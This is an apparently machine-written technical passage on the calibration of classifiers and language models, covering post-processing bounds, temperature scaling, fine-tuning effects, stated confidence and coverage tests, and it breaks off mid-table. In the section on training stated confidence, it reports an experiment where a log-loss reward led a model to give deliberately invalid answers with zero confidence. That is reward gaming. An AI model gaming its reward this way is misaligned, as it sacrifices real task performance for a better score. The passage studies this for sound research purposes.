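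Real networks are at best approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also prove a quantitative version. Let q be the predicted probability of label 1 and z the label, which is 0 or 1. A simple post-processing changes q to q + η(q), where the adjustment η is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes by more than q does. The post-processing gap is the most that any such adjustment can lower the expected squared error. The smooth calibration error is

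smCE = max over η of E[ (z − q) η(q) ]

with η again 1-Lipschitz and between −1 and 1. This measure is more forgiving than a direct comparison of outputs with frequencies, because errors of opposite sign at nearly equal outputs mostly cancel. The theorem is

smCE² ≤ gap ≤ 2 · smCE

The left-hand inequality has a short proof. Take any allowed η, let β = E[(z − q) η(q)], and adjust q by β η(q). The expected squared error becomes

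E[(z − q)²] − 2β² + β² E[η(q)²]

Since η² is at most 1, the squared error falls by at least β². An easy improvement is therefore always available when the smooth calibration error is large. For the model that gives heads a 60% chance on a fair coin, the smooth calibration error is 0.1, and moving the output to 50% lowers the squared error by 0.01.

For the log loss, the adjustment applies to the score before the network converts it to a probability, and the result implies

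smCE ≤ √(gap/2)

This has the same form as the Pinsker limit, with the gap in place of ε. The gap includes only the part of the excess loss that a simple relabelling can remove. It's also much easier to estimate than the full excess loss, because it is the difference between two losses on the same data, so the unknown entropy cancels.

#### Why a network far from the posterior can be calibrated

An image classifier can miss much of the information in a photograph, leaving its loss well above the minimum, and still be calibrated. Its calibration depends only on whether a simple remapping of its predicted probabilities would lower the loss. A deep network, unlike logistic regression, can do this remapping with a few more layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that developers of leading networks would already have added those layers, or trained for longer, if doing so lowered the loss noticeably.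 They also conjecture that gradient descent finds such easy improvements by itself.

"When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?" bounds the calibration error for an idealised form of training, which minimises the expected squared error plus λ times the network's complexity. Suppose every simple post-processing step adds at most 1 to the complexity, and so at most λ to the penalty. At the minimum, no such step can lower the expected squared error by more than λ, because it would then lower the total. It follows that the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

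The theorem covers expected loss on new data in two-class problems. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that its application to real networks is informal. It also predicts that a network trained as well as possible should gain little from simple post-processing. Measurements on image classifiers give mixed support for this.

### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated on average but wrong about particular groups. The single pooled width in the previous section had this problem, with regions too wide for clear events and too narrow for faint ones. Multicalibration is a stricter condition that looks at groups as well. For two classes, it requires

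| E[ c(x, q) (z − q) ] | ≤ γ

for every function c in some chosen class, called the auditors, with values between −1 and 1. If c is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits the average error within that group to γ divided by the group's share of the data.

The companion paper *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising squared error often produces multicalibration too. With all k-node networks as the auditors, every n-node network with the lowest possible squared error is multicalibrated with γ = √α, for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

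To see why, suppose an auditor finds a violation larger than γ. Adding a suitable multiple of the auditor's output to the prediction lowers the squared error by more than γ² = α, and the combined network has only about k more nodes. A violation is therefore possible only at sizes where about k extra nodes would lower the best achievable error by more than α. That error is at most 1 and never increases with size, so it can't drop by that much at many sizes.

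The guarantee is numerically rather weak. With 100-node auditors and γ = 0.1, there can be up to 10,200 unlucky sizes, about 1% of the sizes up to a million nodes. But with γ = 0.1, the guarantee doesn't cover groups that make up less than a tenth of the data. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises the maximum number of unlucky sizes to about a million. A small penalty on network size avoids unlucky sizes altogether. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network, and Błasiok and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that fairness "comes for free" from optimising neural networks.

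### How classifiers become overconfident

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. Twelve years later, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that larger networks no longer were. They used the expected calibration error, or ECE, which considers only the class with the highest probability. It sorts the test predictions into bins by that probability, often 15 of them, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

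ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · | accuracy − average confidence |

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a 5-layer network of an old design had an ECE of 4.9%. A more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, mostly from overconfidence. Greater depth, greater width and weaker weight decay were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues don't claim to have shown what causes it.

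They do suggest a mechanism. Suppose a two-class network labels every training image correctly but mislabels 10% of new ones. Suppose also that its scores for the two classes differ by the same amount, a, for every image. Increasing a then always lowers the training loss.

| Score difference a | Confidence | Training loss | Loss on new images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 90% |
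| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 90% |

The log loss on new images is lowest when the confidence equals the accuracy. After that point, further training slightly lowers the loss on correct predictions but greatly raises it on wrong ones. The network overfits the log loss without losing accuracy. In real networks, accuracy can even improve. During one training run on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues saw the test error fall from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test data got worse.

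*The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation by measuring calibration on the training set as well. The networks were almost perfectly calibrated on that set throughout training. When a large network trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 images of cars and trucks, its ECE on new images was low at first, even while its error rate was above 20%. The ECE rose towards the error rate as the network memorised the training set, as in the example above. Networks that saw fresh images throughout training stayed calibrated.

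Across several network designs, the difference in ECE between new and training images was never larger than the difference in error rate. This pattern is only empirical, but as a rule of thumb, a network that does nearly as well on new data as on its training data is probably well calibrated.

Stopping early would limit the overconfidence, but Berta and colleagues (2025) found that the two parts of the log loss, calibration error and refinement error, reached their minimums at different times during training. Stopping at the lowest total loss therefore minimises neither. They recommend training until the refinement error is lowest and then correcting the calibration, which usually gave a lower final loss in their tests on image classifiers.

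### Temperature scaling

The usual correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibrating neural networks. It adjusts a single number, the temperature T:

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out labelled examples and record the score a_k for each class.
3. Divide every score by T before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
4. Choose the T with the lowest log loss on the held-out examples.
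5. Use the same T for all new inputs.

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. Either way the classes keep their order, so accuracy doesn't change. In the two-class example, a network with a score difference of 5 needs a temperature of about 2.3, which brings its confidence back to 90%.

Minimising the log loss can repair poor calibration that training on the same loss created. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) give the classical explanation that a network with millions of weights can overfit its training set, but a single number fitted to fresh data can hardly overfit. They add that the true explanation may be more complicated, because in some models calibration doesn't steadily get worse as the number of weights grows.

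They also prove that the held-out loss is a convex function of 1/T, which makes the best temperature easy to find. The loss has a single minimum as long as the network makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If the network makes none, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the method would make the network completely certain. This can easily happen by luck when the held-out set is small, and the correction then increases overconfidence. One safeguard is to require T to be at least 1.

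A single temperature can correct only a general excess or lack of confidence. The network in the blurry photograph example gave "cat" a 90% chance and "dog" and "fox" 5% each, when the true chances are 70%, 20% and 10%. The best temperature for such photographs is 1.9, which changes the output to 70%, 15% and 15%. The confidence in "cat" is now right, and the excess loss falls from 0.17 to 0.02 nats, but the output still gives "dog" and "fox" equal chances when a dog is twice as likely. Temperature scaling would not change the logistic curve in the counterexample, because fitting the slope has already found the best temperature.

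Temperature scaling adjusts a single number, which is enough to calibrate a classifier in some idealised problems. Berta and colleagues prove that it removes all the calibration error of a linear classifier that does better than chance when there are two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian distribution of inputs and the same covariance.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, one number was nearly always enough to bring a large improvement:

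| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer ResNet | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet, 161-layer DenseNet | 6.3% | 2.0% |
| ImageNet, 152-layer ResNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |

Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that computes each class's new score from all the old ones, raised the ECE of the CIFAR-100 network to 25.5%. It did so because it had about 10,000 parameters to fit on 5,000 held-out images.

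### Image classifiers since 2021

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the newest were more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017, so accurate networks need not be overconfident. The best were vision transformers and another design that doesn't use convolutions, the local filters of older image networks. Within most families, the larger models were slightly worse calibrated. More pretraining data made no consistent difference to calibration. For one convolutional network, the ECE after temperature scaling was about 1.8% whether it had trained on 1.3 million or 300 million images.

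This last result doesn't fit easily with the idea that large datasets make networks calibrated by preventing overfitting. But all the networks had a final round of training on ImageNet, and they could have overfitted then.

More recently, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet and found that the three newest designs, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were instead underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced their ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1% respectively.

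These results count against the argument that leading networks have no easy improvements left. Training could rescale the scores without an extra layer, by changing the size of the last layer's weights. A likely reason this improvement remains is that such networks often aren't trained on the plain log loss. Label smoothing, for example, is a common technique that replaces a training label of 100% with something like 90%, so the loss is lowest for an output that is less certain than the posterior. Hekler and colleagues mention regularisation and data augmentation among the possible causes but didn't test them separately.

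Calibration results on ImageNet may not carry over to other images. On four medical datasets, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers. Temperature scaling was among the most reliable corrections, but on three of the four datasets the corrections helped less than on ImageNet.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of corrections so far, covering nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. It ranks methods by how much each lowers the Brier score on test data, which in effect estimates the post-processing gap. It does not use ECE for the ranking, because a method can score well on ECE by discarding information, for example by always predicting the overall class frequencies. In its tests, methods that sort predictions into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse.

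On 20 multi-class vision problems, the network's uncorrected output beat fewer than a fifth of the competing methods on average. Structured matrix scaling did best, beating nearly 95% of them. It has as many parameters as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017, but it penalises large corrections according to the number of classes and held-out examples. Ordinary matrix scaling was still hardly better than a single temperature. These win rates don't measure the size of the improvements, and some of the vision predictions come from Hekler and colleagues' networks, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

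For older types of model on two-class tabular data, no correction method consistently beat the uncorrected predictions. Either the models were already close to calibrated, or their held-out sets were too small for the methods to find the right correction. With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling helped the same types of model. It beat about 70% of the competing methods on average, while the uncorrected predictions beat fewer than half.

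## Language models before and after fine-tuning

A language model is also a classifier. Its input x is a stretch of text, and its label z is the next token, a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Developers first pretrain a base model by minimising log loss on a very large collection of text. They then fine-tune it to follow instructions and solve problems, often by reinforcement learning, which maximises a reward instead of minimising log loss. Base models are often well calibrated, but they often lose this calibration after fine-tuning.

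### Next-token prediction as posterior fitting

For a text with tokens z₁ to z_N, pretraining minimises

−Σ log q_φ(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so the sum of the tokens' log losses is the log loss for the whole text. The earlier derivation applies with the preceding text as the input, so the target is the true distribution of next tokens in the kind of text the developers collected. The text needs no manual labeling because each token is the label for the text before it.

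This posterior averages over everything the preceding text doesn't determine. After "I grew up in", the next word depends on who is writing, so the model has to spread its probability over the places where plausible writers grew up. Prior-data fitted networks average over possible data-generating processes in the same way.

Pretraining also avoids much of the overfitting that made image classifiers overconfident. Błasiok and colleagues note that many language models pass through their training text only once, so the training loss is close to the loss on new text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues add that language-model developers monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers monitor accuracy instead, and often keep training while the held-out loss gets worse.

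### Likely text and true statements

The next-token posterior describes how a text would continue, not whether the continuation is true. Suppose 40% of the texts that ask whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon go on to say that it is. A perfect base model then gives "yes" a probability of 40%, which matches the texts exactly even though the Wall is not visible from the Moon.

*Innovation* (2026) describes a framework that defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it outputs a statement absent from Wikipedia.

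Calibration about text carries over to calibration about truth when the text that follows a question is usually the correct answer, as when a multiple-choice exam question is followed by its answer key. "The next token is B" and "B is correct" are almost the same event there, and each answer is a single token, so its probability isn't split among different phrasings.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested this format on models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Calibration got worse when the last option was replaced with "none of the above", which even the largest model chose too rarely. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but to assess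 "none of the above" it has to judge each of the other options separately.

The largest model was also well calibrated when judging whether a given answer was true or false, apart from some overconfidence near 0% and 100%. Judging its own answers was harder. Its probabilities clustered around 50% without examples in the prompt but were reasonably calibrated with them.

### From tokens to meanings

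Most questions don't come with lettered options. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" share one meaning, but the model gives each a separate probability. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured calibration over meanings:

1. Put a question to the model 50 times, sampling an answer from its output distribution each time.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence.
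4. Check whether these confidences are calibrated.

They ran over 650 such evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four datasets of trivia and mathematics. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters.

The explanation extends the post-processing argument from the previous section. Suppose a model is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every phrasing of its most probable answer would lower the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment lowers the loss. The explanation also depends on the assumption that pretraining finds and makes all such adjustments. The underconfident image classifiers show that training can miss easy improvements.

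A language model produces one token at a time, so it has to begin the adjustment at the first token. It can do so only if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will divide between meanings. This seems easy for a question about the capital of France and hard for a problem that needs a page of working. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict each model's own distribution of answers to school mathematics problems. Where the add-on predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

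As this account predicts, base models were miscalibrated when they worked through mathematics problems step by step, a method called chain of thought. They were underconfident, in that their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

### Why calibrated models still state falsehoods

A calibrated model can still make errors, and in some cases calibration makes them unavoidable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of birthdays, because no pattern connects a name to a date. If a person never appears in the training text, a model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates equal probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but a date sampled from them is wrong 99.7% of the time.

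The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know", but if texts of this kind usually give a date, log loss is lowest for a model that gives dates just as often. Most of the uncertainty is in the model's probabilities for different dates, which a user who reads a single sampled date can't see.

Their theorem estimates how common these errors are. Let s be the share of training examples that state a fact appearing only once. By an old result of Alan Turing's, s is also roughly the chance that the next example will concern something entirely new. With N training examples and at least E wrong answers to each question, the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

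s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and s = 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ.

Pretraining keeps δ small, by another version of the post-processing argument. δ is the rate at which the loss changes as one scales the probabilities of all the fairly likely responses up or down together. This rate is zero at a minimum of the loss, so a well-trained base model has to make these errors. The theorem applies only to facts without a pattern. Kalai and colleagues also note that a system could avoid all errors by answering from a fixed database and otherwise responding "I don't know", but its output would no longer match the distribution of the training text.

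### What reinforcement learning optimises

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, and training raises their expected reward. The reward may come from a network trained on human preferences or from a program that checks the final answer. The argument that training approximates posterior inference does not apply here, because it depends on labels drawn from the true distribution and a loss that averages their log-probabilities, both of which reinforcement learning lacks.

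Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain questions, of which 60% have answer A and 40% have answer B. If it gives A a probability of q, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The accuracy of sampled answers is highest at q = 1, while log loss is lowest at q = 0.6. Moving q from 0.6 to 1 raises accuracy from 52% to 60% but ruins the model's calibration, because the model is now certain of an answer that is wrong 40% of the time. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) makes the same point about training with automatic checkers, where the reward depends only on correctness and nothing in the objective discourages confident errors.

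In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley call the general problem distribution collapse. If one response has the highest reward, a model maximizes its expected reward by producing that response every time, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

Ordinary test scoring encourages guessing for a similar reason. If a right answer earns a point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found this kind of scoring in nine of ten popular benchmarks. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

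### The exception: a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model q₀. Training then maximises

J(q) = E_q[ r(z) ] − β D( q ‖ q₀ )

where r(z) is the reward for response z and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible output is

q*(z) = q₀(z) exp( r(z)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this formula for r(z) and substitute the result into J, which gives

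J(q) = β log Z − β D( q ‖ q* )

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is highest when q equals q*. The formula for q* has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the pretrained model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence, for the same reason as with the weight posterior.

For example, suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, only the first earns a reward, and β is 0.5.

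| | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained probability | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| exp(reward/0.5) | 7.39 | 1 |
| Product | 4.43 | 0.40 |
| New probability | 92% | 8% |

With a stronger penalty (β = 1), the probability of the first answer rises only to 80%. With β = 0.1, it exceeds 99.99%, which is close to the collapse that occurs without a penalty.

#### Is the result calibrated?

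The 92% is a correct posterior if the reward represents new evidence that is 7.39 times as probable when the first answer is right. The method doesn't ensure this, because changing β changes the weight of the evidence even if the developers have learned nothing new.

The update can also count the same evidence twice. In the earlier example of questions that the model can't tell apart, A is right 60% of the time, so the average rewards are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β = 0.5, the formula raises A's probability from 60% to 69%. The base model was already calibrated, so the update makes it overconfident. Calibrating the rewards doesn't prevent this, because the rewards in this example are already calibrated, although *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a calibrated reward makes the objective a principled Bayesian update. Calibrated rewards do have advantages, such as being comparable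 between questions.

In this case the update roughly doubles the difference between the two answers' scores, so a temperature of 2 would undo it. For questions where A is right 90% of the time, the required temperature is about 1.7. This may help explain why Kadavath and colleagues, working with a model fine-tuned on human feedback, could largely correct its calibration on three different tests with a single temperature of 2.5.

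The Bayesian result describes the optimum, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen distance from the pretrained model.

### Calibration before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pretrained model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and that fine-tuning made its calibration significantly worse. But fine-tuning also greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions, so it can make answers more truthful while making the probabilities less reliable.

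Comparing models at successive stages of training helps separate the causes. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base Mistral-7B model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which applies log loss to example responses, were better calibrated than a version that was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its loss is not a proper loss for the answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern when it trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on identical data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse.

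Fine-tuning with log loss does not guarantee calibration, however. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), supervised fine-tuning alone raised the rate of highly confident errors in the TÜLU 3 models from 0.28% to 1.16%. DPO and reinforcement learning increased such errors further, by a factor of up to 13.7 across the model families studied. One possible reason TÜLU 3 differed from the Qwen model is that the Qwen model trained on answers to the same kinds of question as the test, whereas TÜLU 3 trained on general instructions. Log loss fits the posterior for the example responses, whose writers may have known things that the model didn't.

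The damage to calibration also depends on when confidence is measured. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning was poorly calibrated before its chain of thought, but its confidence after it was the most useful among the methods compared for identifying reliable solutions.

A base model can help calibrate models fine-tuned from it, and even unrelated models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the small pretrained model Gemma-3-12B to reduce GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0% by adjusting its confidence.

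### Confidence stated in words

Users of many commercial models can't see token probabilities, so they ask the model to state its confidence in words, such as "90% sure". The model generates this number as text. In pretraining it learns how often writers put "90%" after a similar answer, which needn't match how often its own answers are right. A model can therefore have calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

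ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

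The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have been calibrated on average and scored 0.143. Its actual score was better, which means its confidence was higher, on average, when it was right. Overconfidence isn't universal, since Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories of question.

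*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested recent models as question-answering agents. GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident, giving almost all its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Across 123 of these high-confidence answers, its average stated confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% were correct. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence over a wider range.

Stated confidence can be far less accurate on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving. Excluding those already solved or badly posed left 87. In about three weeks the model resolved nine of them, far fewer than the 54 expected from its own estimates.

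| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ranking was still useful. A randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random estimates. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates probably made the overconfidence look worse. If those estimates are noisy, the problems that pass a 50% threshold will include many whose chances the model overestimated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still be calibrated on the problems it selected this way.

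### Training stated confidence with proper losses

If the reward ignores confidence, an obvious repair is to include it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence c with each answer and subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is c = p, and the expected reward is then p². A better answer always earns more, so the model has no reason to sacrifice accuracy for calibration.

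Surprisingly, the log loss doesn't have this property. With the log loss in place of the Brier score, the expected reward at c = p is

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, log |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Under the log version, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores better than a genuine attempt unless the attempt has a better than 65% chance of being right. In an experiment on a simple prediction task, the log-trained model gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, resulting in a perfect ECE and 0% accuracy. The Brier-trained model reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02.

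Both losses are proper, but propriety assumes the forecaster can't influence the outcome. In pretraining the next token is fixed, so the model can lower the loss only by predicting it better. Here the model also chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts, so it can make the prediction easier by choosing one that is clearly wrong. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards also reduced accuracy on practical datasets, mainly on harder questions.

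Even a well-designed reward can run into problems in practice. Models tend to state only a few confidence values, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that this pattern persists through reinforcement learning, which can reward only the values that the model produces. The paper recommends supervised training first, to teach the model to state low confidence on wrong answers without teaching it to imitate those answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict. They separate the two objectives and report better calibration than the other methods they compared, with accuracy similar to that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

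In an older approach that uses neither text nor rewards, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a language model for the probability that it would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, marked each one right or wrong, and trained on these labels with log loss. This is ordinary supervised learning again, so the target is a label posterior, the model's chance of success given the question. The estimates were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but not on other tasks. On Lambada, which involves predicting the last word of a passage, they were uniformly too low and had a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training data reduced the Lambada score to 0.108.

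## How coverage tests work

Researchers check predictions of numerical labels by measuring expected coverage, the share of true labels that fall inside the credible regions. If the posterior is exact, this share equals the regions' credibility level on average.

### The coverage identity

Let C_c(x) be a region that holds a share c of the exact posterior for input x. Labels that occur with this input follow p(z|x), so the chance that the true label lies in the region is

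P( z ∈ C_c(x) | x ) = ∫_C p(z|x) dz = c

The last step is the definition of a credible region. Averaging over inputs changes nothing, because the chance is the same for all of them:

coverage(c) = E_p(x) [ c ] = c

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) points out that this holds for any way of choosing the regions that doesn't depend on the true label. The choice may depend on the input and the network's output.

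The test pairs must come from the joint distribution that defines the posterior. In the toy problem, even if the network has learned the exact posterior, N(x/2, 1/2), its 68% regions contain only 47% of the test labels when those labels have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Thiele notes that sequential methods therefore cannot be tested directly, because they concentrate their simulations around one observation and no longer draw from the original prior.

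The identity also concerns averages, so a single test case shows very little. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with the same toy problem. Suppose the true label is 0 and the reading is 2.1, which is unusual but possible. The exact 68% region runs from 0.34 to 1.76 and excludes the true label. Faulty code that sets both variances to 10 instead of 1 gives a region from −1.19 to 3.29, which includes the true label, so the faulty code looks better on this case alone.

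### From test pairs to a curve

A coverage test has four steps:

1. Draw N fresh pairs (xᵢ, zᵢ) that played no part in training.
2. Run the network on each input to get its distribution q_φ(z|xᵢ).
3. Find the smallest credible region that contains the true label, and record the share uᵢ of the predicted probability inside it.
4. For each level c, plot the share of cases with uᵢ ≤ c against c.

The regions for one input are nested, so the label lies inside the region at level c exactly when uᵢ ≤ c, where uᵢ is the smallest level whose region contains the label. Coverage at every level can therefore be computed from one number per case, as the fraction of cases with uᵢ ≤ c. For the exact posterior, these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the curve of coverage against level follows the diagonal.

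For a reading of x = 2 in the toy problem, the exact posterior is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.71. A true label of 1.7 is 0.99 standard deviations from the centre, so u = 0.68. If the network's output has the same centre but is half as wide, the label is 1.98 standard deviations away and u = 0.95. The table shows the resulting coverage over many cases.

| Output in the toy problem | Coverage at the 50% level | At the 68% level | At the 90% level |
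|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 50% | 68% | 90% |
| Half as wide | 26% | 38% | 59% |
| Twice as wide | 82% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Correct width, centre off by one standard deviation | 33% | 47% | 74% |

With these regions, the network is conservative if the curve is above the diagonal and overconfident if it is below. As the last row shows, regions can miss the truth too often because they are too small or because they are in the wrong place, and the curve alone doesn't distinguish the two causes.

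Some researchers reduce the curve to one number. *Inverse Problems Conditioned on Observation Ensembles* (2026) reports the average distance between the curve and the diagonal over all levels, which is 0.20 for the half-width output. This number is useful for comparing many models, but it doesn't show whether the regions are too large or too small.

### Four ways to rank a label

Thiele explains coverage tests with a guessing game. Someone hides the true label among samples from the network's output, and a player tries to find it. If the output is the exact posterior, no strategy beats chance. Any strategy amounts to sorting the candidates in some order and picking a fixed place in it, so a test can use any sorting rule and check whether the true label turns up in some places too often. Four rules are in common use:

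| Test | Sorts candidates by | Needs from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Highest density | predicted density | samples and densities |
| Rank histogram | value of one quantity | samples |
| Random points (TARP) | distance from a chosen point | samples |
| Base-ordered contours | distance from the centre of a flow's base space | an invertible flow with a Gaussian base |

#### Highest density

Highest-density regions are the smallest credible regions. To find u for one test pair:

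1. Compute the predicted density at the true label.
2. Draw n samples from the network's output and compute the density at each.
3. Set u to the share of samples whose density is higher than the label's.

The algorithm printed in the paper by Lemos and colleagues counts the samples with lower density instead. Followed as written, it would make an overconfident network look conservative.

Most users want highest-density regions, which are as small as possible and can consist of several pieces when the posterior has several peaks. The amount of computation depends on the method. Delaunoy evaluates the density on a grid, which needs a million points for three labels with 100 points each. Glüsenkamp found numerical integration too slow for a three-dimensional posterior over position and direction. Sampling seems to remove most of this difficulty for flows, because 1,000 samples for each of 10,000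 test pairs require only 10 million density evaluations. But the test is impractical for image-generating methods such as diffusion models, which produce samples but have no fast way to compute their density.

Hermans and colleagues noted that the highest-density test can't detect a network that outputs the prior. The test can also miss errors that cancel across the test set. Lemos and colleagues constructed a case with labels spread evenly between −5 and 5. The predicted centre is about two widths too low for labels near 5, correct at 2.5, and about two widths too high for labels just above 0. The pattern is mirrored for negative labels. Measured in predicted widths, the errors over the whole test set follow a standard Gaussian, as they would for an exact posterior. The highest-density curve therefore lies on the diagonal, even though anyone who knew the pattern could correct the predictions.

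#### Rank histograms

Talts and colleagues call their test simulation-based calibration. It works on one number at a time, such as a neutrino's energy:

1. For each test pair, draw L samples from the network's output.
2. Count how many samples are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
3. Plot a histogram of the ranks over all test pairs.

If the posterior is exact, the histogram is flat apart from noise. This is because, given the input, the true value and the L samples are L + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so the true value is equally likely to have any rank among them. This holds exactly for any L, so using few samples makes the test less sensitive but doesn't produce false alarms.

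The histogram's shape helps to identify the fault:

| Shape | Fault in the predicted distributions |
|---|---|
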